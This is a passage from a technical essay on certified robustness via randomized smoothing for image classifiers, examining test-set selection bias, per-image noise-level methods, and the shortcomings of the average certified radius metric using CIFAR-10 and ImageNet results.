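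A simple calculation estimates how much picking the highest score on the test images overstates certified accuracy. Suppose k models have the same true certified accuracy, and each score has a random error with standard error s. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest score exceeds the true accuracy on average by s times the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. This is about 0.85s for 3 models, 1.95s for 24 and 2.75s for 200.

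On 500 ImageNet images, where s is about 2.2 points, the best of 24 equally accurate models would score over 4 points too high. The real excess is smaller, because models tested on the same images share much of their error, and the shared part doesn't affect which one scores highest. If the correlation between the errors of any two models is ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.8 would reduce it to about 2 points for 24 models on ImageNet, and to 0.6 points for 200 models on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Real grids also contain many models that are too far behind the best one to overtake it by luck, which reduces the excess further.

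Choosing the best of several models can't explain the main CIFAR-10 result of Salman and colleagues, a rise in certified accuracy at r = 0.5 from 43% to 58%. On ImageNet, where they chose among up to 24 models, selection might account for a point or two of the seven-point gain. Choosing among three noise levels does little harm, because the accuracies at those levels usually differ by far more than the sampling error.

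Because training varies randomly, the score from the best of many runs is also partly luck, and would be even with an unlimited test set. It would be right for that particular network but too high for the method, so someone who retrained with the same settings would probably get a slightly lower score.

Researchers can avoid test-set selection by choosing σ and the other settings on one set of images and reporting results on another. Setting aside 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for the choice would increase the standard error of the final figures by only about 5%.

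### Equal clean accuracy

Nandi and colleagues propose comparing methods at the same clean accuracy. The evaluator chooses a clean accuracy that the user would accept, such as 75%, and finds the training σ and certification σ that give each method its largest average certified radius at that accuracy. The methods are then compared at those settings. This suits a user who can say how much clean accuracy they would give up but not how large an attack will be. It also removes the main ambiguity of equal-σ tables, which arises when one method has larger radii and the other has higher clean accuracy.

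The result can depend on the target clean accuracy. One method may be better than another at 75% and worse at 60%, so comparing at a single target is little better than comparing at a single radius. Comparing at two or three targets would reveal such a reversal. The proposal also keeps the average certified radius as the final score, with any distortions it introduces. A researcher could instead match clean accuracy and then plot the full certified accuracy curves.

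The larger obstacle is the compute needed for tuning. Changing the certification σ of a trained network takes little compute if the aim is only to reach the target clean accuracy. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image to predict a label from 100 noisy copies, so checking the clean accuracy of one setting on 500 images takes a little over a minute, while certifying them takes 15 hours. A new training σ, however, requires training a new network. Several pairs of training and certification σ will also reach the same clean accuracy, and finding the best pair means certifying each of them. At 15 seconds per image, certifying five candidates on the full CIFAR-10 test set would take about 200 hours for each method, though a smaller set of images or fewer noisy copies would be enough for the search.

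### Choosing σ for each image

All three rules assume that a classifier uses one σ for every image. A single system that chose σ for each image might match the best-σ row at every radius, or even exceed it. Suppose that at r = 0.5 a low σ certifies the first and second of three images, and a high σ certifies the second and third. The best-σ entry is two thirds, but a system that always chose the right σ would certify all three.

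Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, object to comparing a real classifier with the row because the row "does not really construct a concrete classifier on its own". They add that the row assumes advance knowledge of the right σ for each image. That is a little too strong, because at any one radius the same σ is used for all the images, so the user only needs to know the radius. Exceeding the row's values would require knowledge about individual images.

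If a system runs every noise level and returns the label with the largest radius, that radius is not a valid certificate for the system. Suppose the σ = 0.25 classifier labels an image "cat" with a radius of 0.6 and the σ = 1.0 classifier labels it "dog" with a radius of 0.5, so the system returns "cat". If an attacker moves the image by 0.2, each radius can change by at most 0.2, so the radius for "cat" may fall to 0.4 while the one for "dog" rises to 0.7. The system then switches to the σ = 1.0 classifier and returns "dog", although the image moved by less than 0.6 and neither classifier changed its label. A valid certificate therefore has to cover the choice of σ as well as the label.

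#### Multiscale: start with the most noise

Jeong and Shin's method, usually called Multiscale, tries the noise levels from highest to lowest. It stops at the first σ where one label clearly has more than half of the noisy copies and returns that label. If no level produces a clear majority, it abstains.

The classifier at which the search stopped keeps its majority within the usual radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The certificate must also ensure that no classifier with a higher σ starts giving another label a majority, because the search would then stop there. If another label has a probability of at most q at a higher noise level σ′, a perturbation must be at least σ′Φ⁻¹(1 − q) long to raise that probability to one half. The certified radius is the smallest of these distances.

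For example, suppose the σ = 1.0 classifier gives no label a majority on an image, and the most frequent wrong label has probability at most 0.3. At σ = 0.5, the correct label has probability at least 0.95. The σ = 0.5 classifier alone would have a radius of 0.82, but a perturbation of length 0.52 might give the wrong label a majority at σ = 1.0, so the certified radius is 0.52.

The order of the search can also reduce the certified radius. If the correct label has a probability of 0.55 at σ = 1.0, the search stops there with a radius of 0.13, even if σ = 0.5 would have given 0.82. Sun, Mao and Vechev criticize Multiscale for tending to choose too high a σ.

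Wrong majorities are also a problem because they end the search. In one CIFAR-10 experiment by Jeong and Shin, the σ = 1.0 classifier alone reached no majority on 43.8% of the images and a wrong majority on 7.6%. Adding lower noise levels reduced the failures to reach a majority to 5.0% but raised the wrong majorities to 14.5%. Jeong and Shin fine-tune the diffusion model to produce more varied outputs when the result would otherwise be confidently wrong, so that the search can continue.

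#### Dual Randomized Smoothing: predict σ, then classify

Sun, Mao and Vechev use a second network, the variance estimator, to choose σ for each image from a few candidate noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. An ordinary smoothed classifier then labels the image at the chosen level.

The estimator is a smoothed classifier whose "labels" are noise levels, so CERTIFY can compute a radius R_σ within which its choice stays the same. Inside that radius σ is constant, so the usual theorem applies and gives a radius R_c for the label. The system's certified radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c. Each certificate gets half of the failure probability α, which keeps the total chance of an overstated radius to at most α. Halving α reduces the radius very little. In one example with σ = 1.0, it falls from 2.2900 to 2.2877.

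Sun, Mao and Vechev certify each training image at every candidate σ, then train the estimator to favor the levels with larger radii. Preparing these training labels for ImageNet took about 42 hours on 128 GPUs. With the trained estimator, certification takes 22.6 seconds per image on average, compared with 14.1 for a single σ and 20.2 for Multiscale.

#### Do these systems reach the row?

The CIFAR-10 results below come from the conference version of *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. "Tuned" means that the system also fine-tunes a network, which is the classifier for the dual system and the diffusion model for Multiscale. The best-σ row and the plain σ = 0.5 classifier use untuned networks.

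| Radius r | Best-σ row | Plain σ = 0.5 | Dual, untuned | Dual, tuned | Multiscale, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6% | 73.5% | 68.3% | 70.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.25 | 73.9% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 57.5% | 54.8% |
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 49.5% | 41.3% | 45.3% | 39.2% |
| 0.75 | 38.2% | 38.2% | 29.0% | 34.2% | 28.5% |
| 1.0 | 28.6% | 28.6% | 19.9% | 24.7% | 21.3% |
| 1.25 | 19.5% | 19.5% | 12.7% | 17.8% | 16.0% |
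| 1.5 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 7.6% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| 1.75 | 7.3% | 0% | 4.7% | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| 2.0 | 4.9% | 0% | 3.5% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

With the same untuned networks, the dual system is below the best-σ row at every radius. It is also below the plain σ = 0.5 classifier at every radius up to 1.5, the last one in the table that σ = 0.5 can reach. Tuning narrows the difference, but the plain classifier still leads through r = 1.25, by 2 to 5 points, and falls behind only at 1.5. That comparison favors the dual system, because the plain classifier had no tuning. When Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier on CIFAR-10, their best-σ entries rose by about 3 points. (An earlier version of the paper has figures for the dual system that differ by up to 1.5 points, with the same ordering throughout.)

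Sun, Mao and Vechev emphasize the tuned dual system's relative gains over Multiscale, which are 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. The plain σ = 0.5 classifier beats Multiscale by even more at all three radii. Sun, Mao and Vechev also write, correctly, that no single σ performs well at both small and large radii, and the dual system is far better than σ = 1.0 at small radii. Compared with σ = 0.5, the dual system's certified accuracy is a few points lower at most radii, and in return it certifies under 10% of the images beyond radius 1.6.

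The pattern is the same on ImageNet. The plain σ = 0.5 classifier has certified accuracies of 74.4%, 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% at radii 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, compared with 74.0%, 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6% for the tuned dual system. At radius 2.0, which σ = 0.5 can't certify, the plain σ = 1.0 classifier has 24.0% and the dual system has 17.0%.

The ImageNet comparison with Multiscale changed between versions of the paper. The earlier version copied Multiscale's figures from Jeong and Shin, who had used a different classifier, and the dual system led by 48.0% to 27.5% at r = 1.0 and by 17.0% to 14.1% at r = 2.0. In the conference version, Multiscale has 41.0% and 25.2% at those radii, so the dual system's lead at r = 1.0 is two thirds smaller and it is clearly behind at r = 2.0.

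Both systems do much better when they leave out σ = 1.0. They then gain clean accuracy over a single σ = 0.5 classifier and lose little certified accuracy at larger radii. With the candidates 0.25 and 0.5, the untuned dual system reaches 78.4% at r = 0 on CIFAR-10, 5 points more than the plain σ = 0.5 classifier, and is at most 2.7 points behind it at any tabulated radius up to 1.5. For Multiscale on ImageNet, Jeong and Shin report 75.0% at r = 0 with these two levels, compared with 65.8% for σ = 0.5 alone, and the two are within a point of each other at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

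Adding σ = 1.0 back to the dual system's candidates lowers certified accuracy by about 9 points at r = 0 and 6 points at r = 1.0, and the system then certifies about 5% of the images at r = 1.75. So the builder of a per-image system still has to decide, when choosing the candidate noise levels, how much accuracy at small radii to give up in order to certify images at larger radii. A fair test would compare such a system with each candidate σ used alone, with the same networks and tuning.

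## Averaging the radii: what the average certified radius rewards

Papers on training methods for smoothing usually also report each model's average certified radius (ACR). This is the mean certified radius over the test set, with a radius of zero for every image that the smoothed classifier mislabels or abstains on. Zhai and colleagues introduced ACR because certified accuracy curves that cross give no ranking. In their CIFAR-10 comparison at σ = 0.5, the curves of MACER and SmoothAdv cross, but MACER has the higher ACR, 0.726 compared with 0.709.

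Other researchers soon adopted ACR. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) used it to compare models that trade accuracy against robustness, and *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022), which introduced the CAT-RS training method, lists it as one of two major metrics. *SmoothMix* (2021) gives the usual argument for ACR, which is that wrong predictions count as zero, so a model that loses clean accuracy also loses ACR. Nandi and colleagues apply the same argument to the noise level. Raising σ enlarges some radii and reduces others to zero, so it doesn't automatically raise the average.

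Sun and colleagues want the field to stop using ACR. They argue from theory that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR, and that ACR is far more sensitive to images the model already handles well than to the rest. Both claims follow from the radius formula, so they can be checked by hand.

### The area under the curve

ACR equals the area under the certified accuracy curve. Zhai and colleagues state this without proof, but the proof is short. Take one image out of n, with certified radius R. It adds 1/n to certified accuracy at every radius up to R and nothing beyond, so its contribution to the curve is a strip of height 1/n and length R, with area R/n. The whole curve is a stack of n such strips. Its area is the sum of all the radii divided by n, which is the ACR:

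ACR = ∫₀^∞ (certified accuracy at r) dr.

The ten radii used earlier to draw a curve (0, 0, 0, 0.12, 0.35, 0.64, 0.88, 1.16, 1.55 and 1.90) add up to 6.60, so their average is 0.66. The area under the curve is also 0.66. Certified accuracy is 70% over the first 0.12 of radius, then 60% over the next 0.23, 50% over 0.29, 40% over 0.24, 30% over 0.28, 20% over 0.39 and 10% over 0.35, and the area is the sum of each accuracy multiplied by its length.

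A reader can use the identity to estimate an ACR that a paper doesn't report. The estimate is the sum of the certified accuracies in a row, with the first and last halved, multiplied by the spacing between columns. For MACER at σ = 0.5 this gives 0.71, and the area between the last column and the largest certifiable radius adds 0.01 to 0.02. The published value is 0.726.

MACER's ACR lead of 0.017 is the difference between two larger areas. Below r = 1.0, MACER's curve is higher, and the area between the curves is about 0.09. Beyond 1.0, SmoothAdv's curve is higher, and the area is about 0.07. Someone who sees only the two averages can't tell whether the curves cross like this or are nearly identical.

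ACR is the area under the certified accuracy curve, so it gives every radius the same weight. If attack sizes were spread evenly between zero and the ceiling of 1.9, the chance that a random image has a certificate against a random attack would be the ACR divided by the ceiling, or 38% for MACER and 37% for SmoothAdv. Using ACR therefore implicitly assumes that attack sizes are spread evenly up to a ceiling that depends on σ, N and α rather than on what an attacker might do.

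Like any mean, ACR has a standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the radii. For the model with the highest ACR at σ = 0.5 in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, s is about 0.8 (estimated from its published curve), so the standard error on 10,000 images is 0.008. That model's ACR is 0.760 and the runner-up, CAT-RS, has 0.757, a gap smaller than the standard error. Papers report ACR to three decimals, but differences in the third decimal mean little.

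### What a small rise in p_A is worth

Training changes p_A, and therefore the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Which images ACR rewards depends on how much a small rise in p_A increases the radius.

Write z = Φ⁻¹(p_A), so that p_A = Φ(z). The slope of Φ at z is φ(z), the height of the standard bell curve there. Raising z by a small amount dz therefore raises p_A by φ(z)dz. Turned around, raising p_A by dp raises z by dp/φ(z), and it raises the radius by

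σ / φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)) × dp.

The bell curve is 0.399 high in the middle and falls off very quickly, so the factor in front of dp grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. At σ = 1 its values are:

| p_A | Radius | Radius gained per unit of p_A |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 5.7 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 37.5 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 297 |
| 0.99993 (the ceiling) | 3.81 | about 3,600 |

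Sun and colleagues call an image hard if its p_A is below 0.5 and easy if it is above. Small improvements in p_A on hard images don't raise the average certified radius. On easy images, the same small improvement raises the average over a thousand times more when p_A is at the ceiling than when it is just above 0.5.

The same factor appears when the area is written in terms of p_A. Substituting r = σΦ⁻¹(p) into the integral gives

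ACR = ∫ from 0.5 to 1 of (share of images with p_A ≥ p) × σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) dp.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives an equivalent version, which averages the radius over the density of p_A and also starts at 0.5. With the usual settings, the integral stops at 0.99993. About 34% of the total weight lies between p = 0.5 and 0.9, 27% between 0.9 and 0.99, and 39% above 0.99.

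In the worked example at σ = 0.5, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds slightly more radius than an image with a p_A of 0.76 has in total. Sun and colleagues use the same pair to criticize ACR. The first improvement corrects 900 of every 100,000 noisy copies, while raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 corrects 76,000, yet both raise ACR by about the same amount. The comparison slightly exaggerates the problem, because two thirds of the second improvement happens below 0.5, where no radius is available, so the whole radius comes from the step from 0.5 to 0.76.

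The extreme factors also apply only over very small ranges of p_A. An image at 0.999 can gain only another 0.72 before it reaches the ceiling, even though the factor there is 297 or more, while an image that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 gains 1.28. The large factors therefore don't imply that nearly all of a model's ACR comes from images with p_A close to 1.

ACR rewards unevenness in p_A across images. Suppose two images both have a p_A of 0.8 at σ = 1, so each has a radius of 0.84, and so does the average. If one p_A rises to 0.999 and the other falls to 0.601, the mean p_A stays the same, but the radii become 3.09 and 0.26, and the average doubles to 1.67.

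Zhai and colleagues encountered the same factor in training. MACER puts the certified radius into its training loss, and each step changes the network in proportion to the slope of the loss. An image with p_A near 1 would produce enormous steps, a problem known as exploding gradients. MACER keeps the slope bounded by ending the penalty at a target radius.

The cap is high, since the main experiments set the target at 4σ, slightly above 3.8σ, the largest radius CERTIFY can report with the usual settings. With two classes, the slope at the target is still about 7,500σ. Images that the smoothed classifier mislabels get only the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

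### A classifier that ignores the image

Sun and colleagues prove that, for any target M and any failure probability α, a classifier that gives every image the same label has an ACR above M at some sampling budget N.

To prove it, let the data have K classes and choose the most common label, which belongs to at least 1/K of the images. Each of those images reaches the radius ceiling, σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)), and the others count as zero. Hence

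ACR ≥ (σ/K) Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the right-hand side grows without limit. To find a sufficient N, require α^(1/N) > Φ(KM/σ) and take logarithms, which gives (ln α)/N > ln Φ(KM/σ). Both logarithms are negative, so dividing by ln Φ(KM/σ) reverses the inequality:

N > ln α / ln Φ(KM/σ).

The published proof has this fraction upside down, but the error doesn't affect the theorem. With α = 0.001, the inverted fraction would give N = 2 for every M, which is too few noisy copies to certify anything.

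In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) show that a certificate alone is not evidence of a correct prediction. Their example is a similar classifier, which certifies every input but is usually wrong. ACR partly avoids this problem because the constant classifier gets credit for only one class.

No one will inflate an ACR by accident in the way the theorem describes, because it would take far too many samples. The rest of this subsection is arithmetic from the formulas, except where it cites trained networks. The best ACR in Sun and colleagues' comparison is 0.844. With ten balanced classes, as in CIFAR-10, and with σ = 1 and α = 0.001, the constant classifier could beat that through the sampling budget alone only if N exceeded ln(0.001)/ln Φ(8.44), or about 4 × 10¹⁷ noisy copies per image. At the speed of Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, that would take two million years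 for one image.

Raising the noise level is a much easier way to get a high ACR. At N = 100,000 the constant classifier has an ACR of 3.81σ/10, or about 0.38σ. That is 0.10 at σ = 0.25 and 0.38 at σ = 1, well below any trained model in the comparison. But noise doesn't reduce the accuracy of a classifier that ignores its input, so its ACR keeps growing in proportion to σ. At σ = 2.5 its ACR is 0.95, higher than that of any model in the table.

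In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise at levels up to 3.00. They reported the mean radius over all images, the mean radius over correctly classified images, and the accuracy on each class. Dividing the first mean by the second gives the approximate overall accuracy.

| σ | ACR, trained | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy on the worst class | ACR, constant classifier |
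|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 82% | 68% | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 75% | 55% | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 64% | 42% | 0.19 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 47% | 21% | 0.38 |
| 1.50 | 0.44 | 35% | 10% | 0.57 |
| 2.00 | 0.38 | 27% | 5% | 0.76 |
| 3.00 | 0.32 | 18% | 1% | 1.14 |

At σ = 1.5 and above, the constant classifier has a higher ACR than the trained network, although it labels only 10% of the images correctly. The trained networks also become somewhat like the constant classifier, with accuracy at σ = 3.00 ranging from 41% on the best class to 1% on the worst.

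The theorem also matters when there are few classes or when one class dominates. If the most common class makes up a share q of the images, the constant classifier scores 3.81qσ. On a balanced two-class problem at σ = 1, that is 1.91, while a classifier that labels every image correctly with a p_A of 0.9 scores only about 1.27. (Sun and colleagues use this pair to show that the ranking can also reverse with N.) If 90% of a hospital's scans are healthy, a classifier that always predicts "healthy" scores 3.43σ, and one that labels every scan correctly would need a p_A of about 0.9997 on every scan to match it. By contrast, with ImageNet's thousand balanced classes, the constant classifier would need a σ of about 280 to match 1.071, the best ACR that Sun and colleagues report on ImageNet.

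So the theorem does not affect most published comparisons. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with σ up to 1 and N = 100,000, a network must use the image to get a high ACR.

### More noise, higher average

The same problem appears in a milder form at the usual noise levels. For each σ, the model with the highest ACR in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results was trained with their own method, which they designed to raise ACR by concentrating on easy images. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

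| σ | ACR | Accuracy at r = 0 | Mean radius of correct images | Area up to r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.564 | 76.6% | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.760 | 59.3% | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 0.844 | 42.0% | 2.01 | 0.28 |

Someone who chose σ by ACR would pick the last model, which fails on 58% of unperturbed images. The highest ACRs on ImageNet follow the same pattern, though they come from three different training methods. These ACRs are 0.532, 0.846 and 1.071, and the corresponding accuracies at r = 0 are 65.3%, 54.6% and 43.6%.

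ACR is σ times the average of Φ⁻¹(p_A), where failures count as zero. Doubling σ therefore raises ACR unless that average falls by at least half. In the CIFAR-10 models, the average falls by 33% at the first doubling (from 2.26 to 1.52) and by 44% at the second (to 0.84), so ACR rises both times.

The last column reverses the order. If only perturbations up to 0.75 matter, σ = 0.25 is the best choice by a wide margin. The σ = 0.5 model overtakes it in area only when radii beyond about 1.2 count, and the σ = 1.0 model overtakes the σ = 0.5 model only when radii beyond about 2.8 do. Choosing σ by ACR therefore means preparing for attacks of that size, even if none are expected.

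The noisiest model doesn't always have the highest ACR. With plain Gaussian training, Sun and colleagues report ACRs of 0.486, 0.562 and 0.534 at the three noise levels, so choosing by ACR would give σ = 0.5. ACR also peaks near σ = 0.5 for the networks of Mohapatra and colleagues, as expected from the argument of Nandi and colleagues. ACR can still be a poor guide, though. In the longer table, the network at σ = 3.00 has a higher ACR than the one at σ = 0.12 (0.32 against 0.28), even though its accuracy is 18% against 82%.

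Selecting by ACR can lead to the same kind of choice between models with equal σ. Of the two SmoothAdv models at σ = 0.5 described earlier, the one that Zhai and colleagues selected by ACR has an ACR of 0.709 and 50% accuracy at r = 0. The one in Sun and colleagues' table has a lower ACR, 0.684, but 65.3% accuracy at r = 0. Most users would prefer the second model unless they worry mainly about large perturbations.

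Choosing the σ that gives the largest radius for each image, as the variance estimator of Sun, Mao and Vechev tries to do, also maximizes ACR, but for a single correctly labeled image a larger radius is at least as good against an attack of any size. ACR becomes misleading when larger radii on some images offset failures on others.

### Does a failure cost enough?

ACR does penalize lost accuracy, as *SmoothMix* argues, but the penalty for losing an image equals the radius that image had. The images a model is most likely to lose have p_A just above 0.5, so their radii are close to zero.

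The Gaussian model in Sun and colleagues' table at σ = 0.5 shows how little ACR can fall when a model fails on images with small radii. Its certified accuracy is 68.7% at r = 0 and 57.6% at r = 0.25, so 11.1% of the images have a positive radius below 0.25. If the model failed on all of them, certified accuracy at r = 0 would fall by 11 points. ACR, which starts at 0.562, would fall by at most 0.028, and by about 0.014 if their radii average 0.125. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on fewer than 4% of the images would offset that 0.014 loss.

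### Is the weighting wrong?

ACR can reasonably be defended on the grounds that a larger certified radius rules out more attacks. ACR also counts an extra 0.1 of radius the same on an image that already has 3.0 as on one that has 0.2. The steep factors appear only when we measure improvement in p_A, which is an odd scale near 1. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 corrects few noisy copies but makes errors ten times rarer, which is a substantial change in the network.

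Any summary has to weight the radii somehow. Certified accuracy at r = 0.5 puts all the weight on one radius, so it counts an image with a radius of 0.51 fully and an image with a radius of 0.49 not at all. Like ACR, it ignores hard images. Risse and colleagues showed that someone can make either of two classifiers look better by choosing the threshold, and an average at least removes that choice.

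I think the defense succeeds against the charge that the weighting is absurd and fails to show that it's useful.

 

A user's benefit is rarely proportional to the radius. Once an image's certificate covers the largest perturbation an attacker would use, a larger radius adds no benefit, but it still raises the ACR until it reaches the maximum that can be certified. Zhai and colleagues define the goal of robust training as a high chance of being correct and robust at a given perturbation size, and any radius beyond that size does not serve this goal.

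Some of that surplus can't be right for every image. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 images from different classes that Risse and colleagues found was 3.61 apart. At σ = 2.5, the constant classifier certifies a radius of 9.5 around each image it gets right. A region that size around either image in that pair would contain the other, which has a different label, but ACR would still count the full radius.

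An evaluator who wants a single number can choose the weighting openly by capping each radius R at a limit c before averaging. This average is the area under the curve up to c, as in the last column of the noise-level table. For the MACER and SmoothAdv models at σ = 0.5, a limit of 1.0 widens MACER's narrow lead to a clear one, about 0.53 against 0.44. A different limit can change the ranking, but readers can see which limit was chosen and disagree with it.

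### Counting for more and being easier to improve

Because of the weighting, a given rise in p_A adds more to ACR on an easy image, but this doesn't mean that easy images are easier to improve, and Sun and colleagues do not claim that they are. Their remark that a training algorithm can raise ACR more efficiently by focusing on easy images does rely on some assumption about how hard those images are to improve, because efficiency depends on how much training an improvement takes as well as how much it adds to ACR. If raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.991 took a hundred times as much training as raising it from 0.6 to 0.601, the larger gain in ACR would not justify the extra training.

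Raising p_A does seem to take more effort as it approaches 1. Sun and colleagues note that Gaussian training rarely produces a useful noise sample when p_A is close to 1. Their CIFAR-10 models train for 150 epochs (passes through the training set) with four noisy copies of each image per epoch. An image whose p_A stayed at 0.999 would produce an average of 0.6 misclassified copies over the whole run, so ordinary training would have very few errors to learn from. Their own method has to search for noise that causes an error.

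Training methods also don't maximize ACR directly. ACR depends on counts of labels, which have no usable gradient, so researchers train on substitute losses and compute ACR afterward. But a researcher who tries many losses and settings and keeps those with the highest ACR can still end up favoring easy images, even if no loss was designed to do so.

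## Testing the critique: what training methods with a higher average do to hard inputs

If researchers keep the methods with the highest ACR, and ACR rewards gains on easy images, newer methods may do worse on hard ones. Sun and colleagues looked for this effect in trained networks. They also built a training method that deliberately neglects hard images, to see whether it would reach a record ACR.

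### How many papers rely on ACR

ACR can only have influenced the field if researchers use it to judge methods. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on randomized smoothing from 2020 to 2024. Ten of the papers customize the model and claim the best results so far. Eight of those ten use ACR, and seven base the claim on ACR alone.

A paper that bases a claim on ACR may also report other results. Zhai and colleagues print certified accuracy at ten radii next to each ACR on CIFAR-10, so readers can see any loss at small radii, although the abstract mentions only the larger averages. The October 2024 version of the critique called ACR the single most important metric in the field, while the conference version calls it widely used, which fits the survey better.

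### What the trained networks gain and lose

Sun and colleagues compared Gaussian training with SmoothAdv, MACER, Consistency, SmoothMix and CAT-RS. SmoothMix calibrates the confidence of the smoothed classifier, and CAT-RS separates hard from easy images and uses a different loss for each. They used the original networks where these were public and retrained the others with the original settings. The table below gives certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. The last column is their own method, called the constructed method from here on.

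| Measure | Gaussian | MACER | SmoothAdv | Consistency | SmoothMix | CAT-RS | Constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACR | 0.562 | 0.680 | 0.684 | 0.716 | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.760 |
| r = 0 | 68.7% | 64.7% | 65.3% | 64.1% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 59.3% |
| r = 0.25 | 57.6% | 57.4% | 57.8% | 57.6% | 55.2% | 56.8% | 54.8% |
| r = 0.5 | 45.7% | 49.5% | 49.9% | 50.3% | 49.3% | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| r = 0.75 | 34.0% | 42.1% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 43.3% | 44.6% | 44.4% |
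| r = 1.0 | 23.7% | 34.0% | 33.7% | 35.9% | 37.6% | 38.5% | 38.9% |
| r = 1.25 | 15.9% | 26.4% | 26.0% | 29.1% | 32.1% | 32.7% | 34.1% |
| r = 1.5 | 9.4% | 19.2% | 19.5% | 22.6% | 26.4% | 27.1% | 29.0% |
| r = 1.75 | 4.8% | 12.0% | 12.9% | 16.0% | 20.5% | 20.6% | 23.0% |

All five earlier methods are 3.4 to 8.1 points less accurate than Gaussian training at r = 0. The gap is 2.6 to 7.9 points at σ = 0.25 and 5.8 to 12.0 points at σ = 1.0. But the five methods certify two to three times as many images at r = 1.5.

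The distribution of p_A has the same pattern. At every noise level, more images have a p_A near 0 and more have a p_A near 1 with the newer methods than with Gaussian training. Gaussian training has the most images with p_A above any threshold from 0.5 to about 0.65, but the other methods have more at higher thresholds. On ImageNet, the newer methods also have more images with p_A below 0.5.

Not all of these drops in p_A harm a user. An image whose p_A falls from 0.3 to 0.05 had no certificate to lose, and the smoothed classifier most likely mislabeled it already. If p_A falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the image loses its certificate and probably its correct label. Only drops that cross 0.5 lower certified accuracy at r = 0, so the losses above measure the damage better than the number of images near p_A = 0 does.

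Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition model that has a high ACR but never learns some difficult faces, and their summary for the conference warns of unfairness. A net loss of five points is consistent with that, but it doesn't show which images are affected. An evaluation would have to report results by class or by group to support the warning.

### A stronger baseline changes both sides of the comparison

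The gains and losses also depend on which Gaussian network serves as the baseline. Zhai and colleagues used the networks that Cohen and colleagues had released, while Sun and colleagues used stronger ones:

| Gaussian training on CIFAR-10 | Noisy copies per image | ACR, σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline in Zhai and colleagues | 1 | 0.416 | 0.491 | 0.458 |
| MACER with its radius penalty off | 16 | 0.488 | 0.515 | – |
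| Baseline in Sun and colleagues | 4 | 0.486 | 0.562 | 0.534 |

The baselines in the top and bottom rows were both trained for 150 epochs. The main known difference is that training for the stronger one used four noisy copies of each image per epoch instead of one. Sun and colleagues chose four because recent methods use that number.

The middle row supports this explanation at σ = 0.25. Without the radius penalty, MACER is ordinary training on noisy images, yet with 16 copies and 440 epochs it reaches 0.488. At σ = 0.5, the same change adds only 0.024 to the older baseline, so the number of copies can't be the full explanation there. The two groups also combine the copies differently. Zhai and colleagues average the predicted probabilities before taking the logarithm, while Sun and colleagues average the losses.

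MACER's published gain in average certified radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.140, from 0.416 to 0.556. The stronger Gaussian baseline accounts for half of that gain (0.070), 30% of the gain at σ = 0.5, and 23% at σ = 1.0. Part of the published gain therefore comes from more training on noise rather than from the radius penalty.

Comparing against the older baseline makes the newer methods' gains look larger and hides most of their loss in certified accuracy at small radii. At σ = 0.25, the older baseline has 75% certified accuracy at r = 0, and four of the five newer methods match or exceed that. All five fall below the stronger baseline's 81.3%.

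### A higher ACR without the loss

Sun and colleagues write that existing training strategies reduce robustness on hard images "consistently". Experiments by Zhai and colleagues contain an exception. They varied λ, the weight of MACER's radius penalty, and at σ = 0.5 they found:

| λ | ACR | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.515 | 69% | 56% | 44% | 31% | 21% | 13% | 6% | 2% |
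| 2 | 0.709 | 70% | 61% | 53% | 43% | 36% | 27% | 18% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.726 | 66% | 60% | 53% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| 16 | 0.711 | 60% | 56% | 51% | 45% | 36% | 30% | 21% | 14% |

With λ = 2, the network certifies more images than with λ = 0 at every radius and achieves 92% of the ACR gain from λ = 4. It also beats the stronger Gaussian baseline at every radius, though it trained for almost three times as many epochs with four times as many copies. For some images with p_A already below 0.5, p_A may have fallen further, and the table would not show this. But the number of images above 0.5 didn't fall, so a large rise in ACR does not require a loss of certified accuracy at r = 0.

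Zhai and colleagues used λ = 4 for their main results because it worked best. That choice raises ACR by 0.017 and lowers certified accuracy at r = 0 by 4 points. Using ACR influenced this decision in the direction that Sun and colleagues describe, but most of the gain in ACR came before accuracy at r = 0 began to fall.

### Which images drive the training

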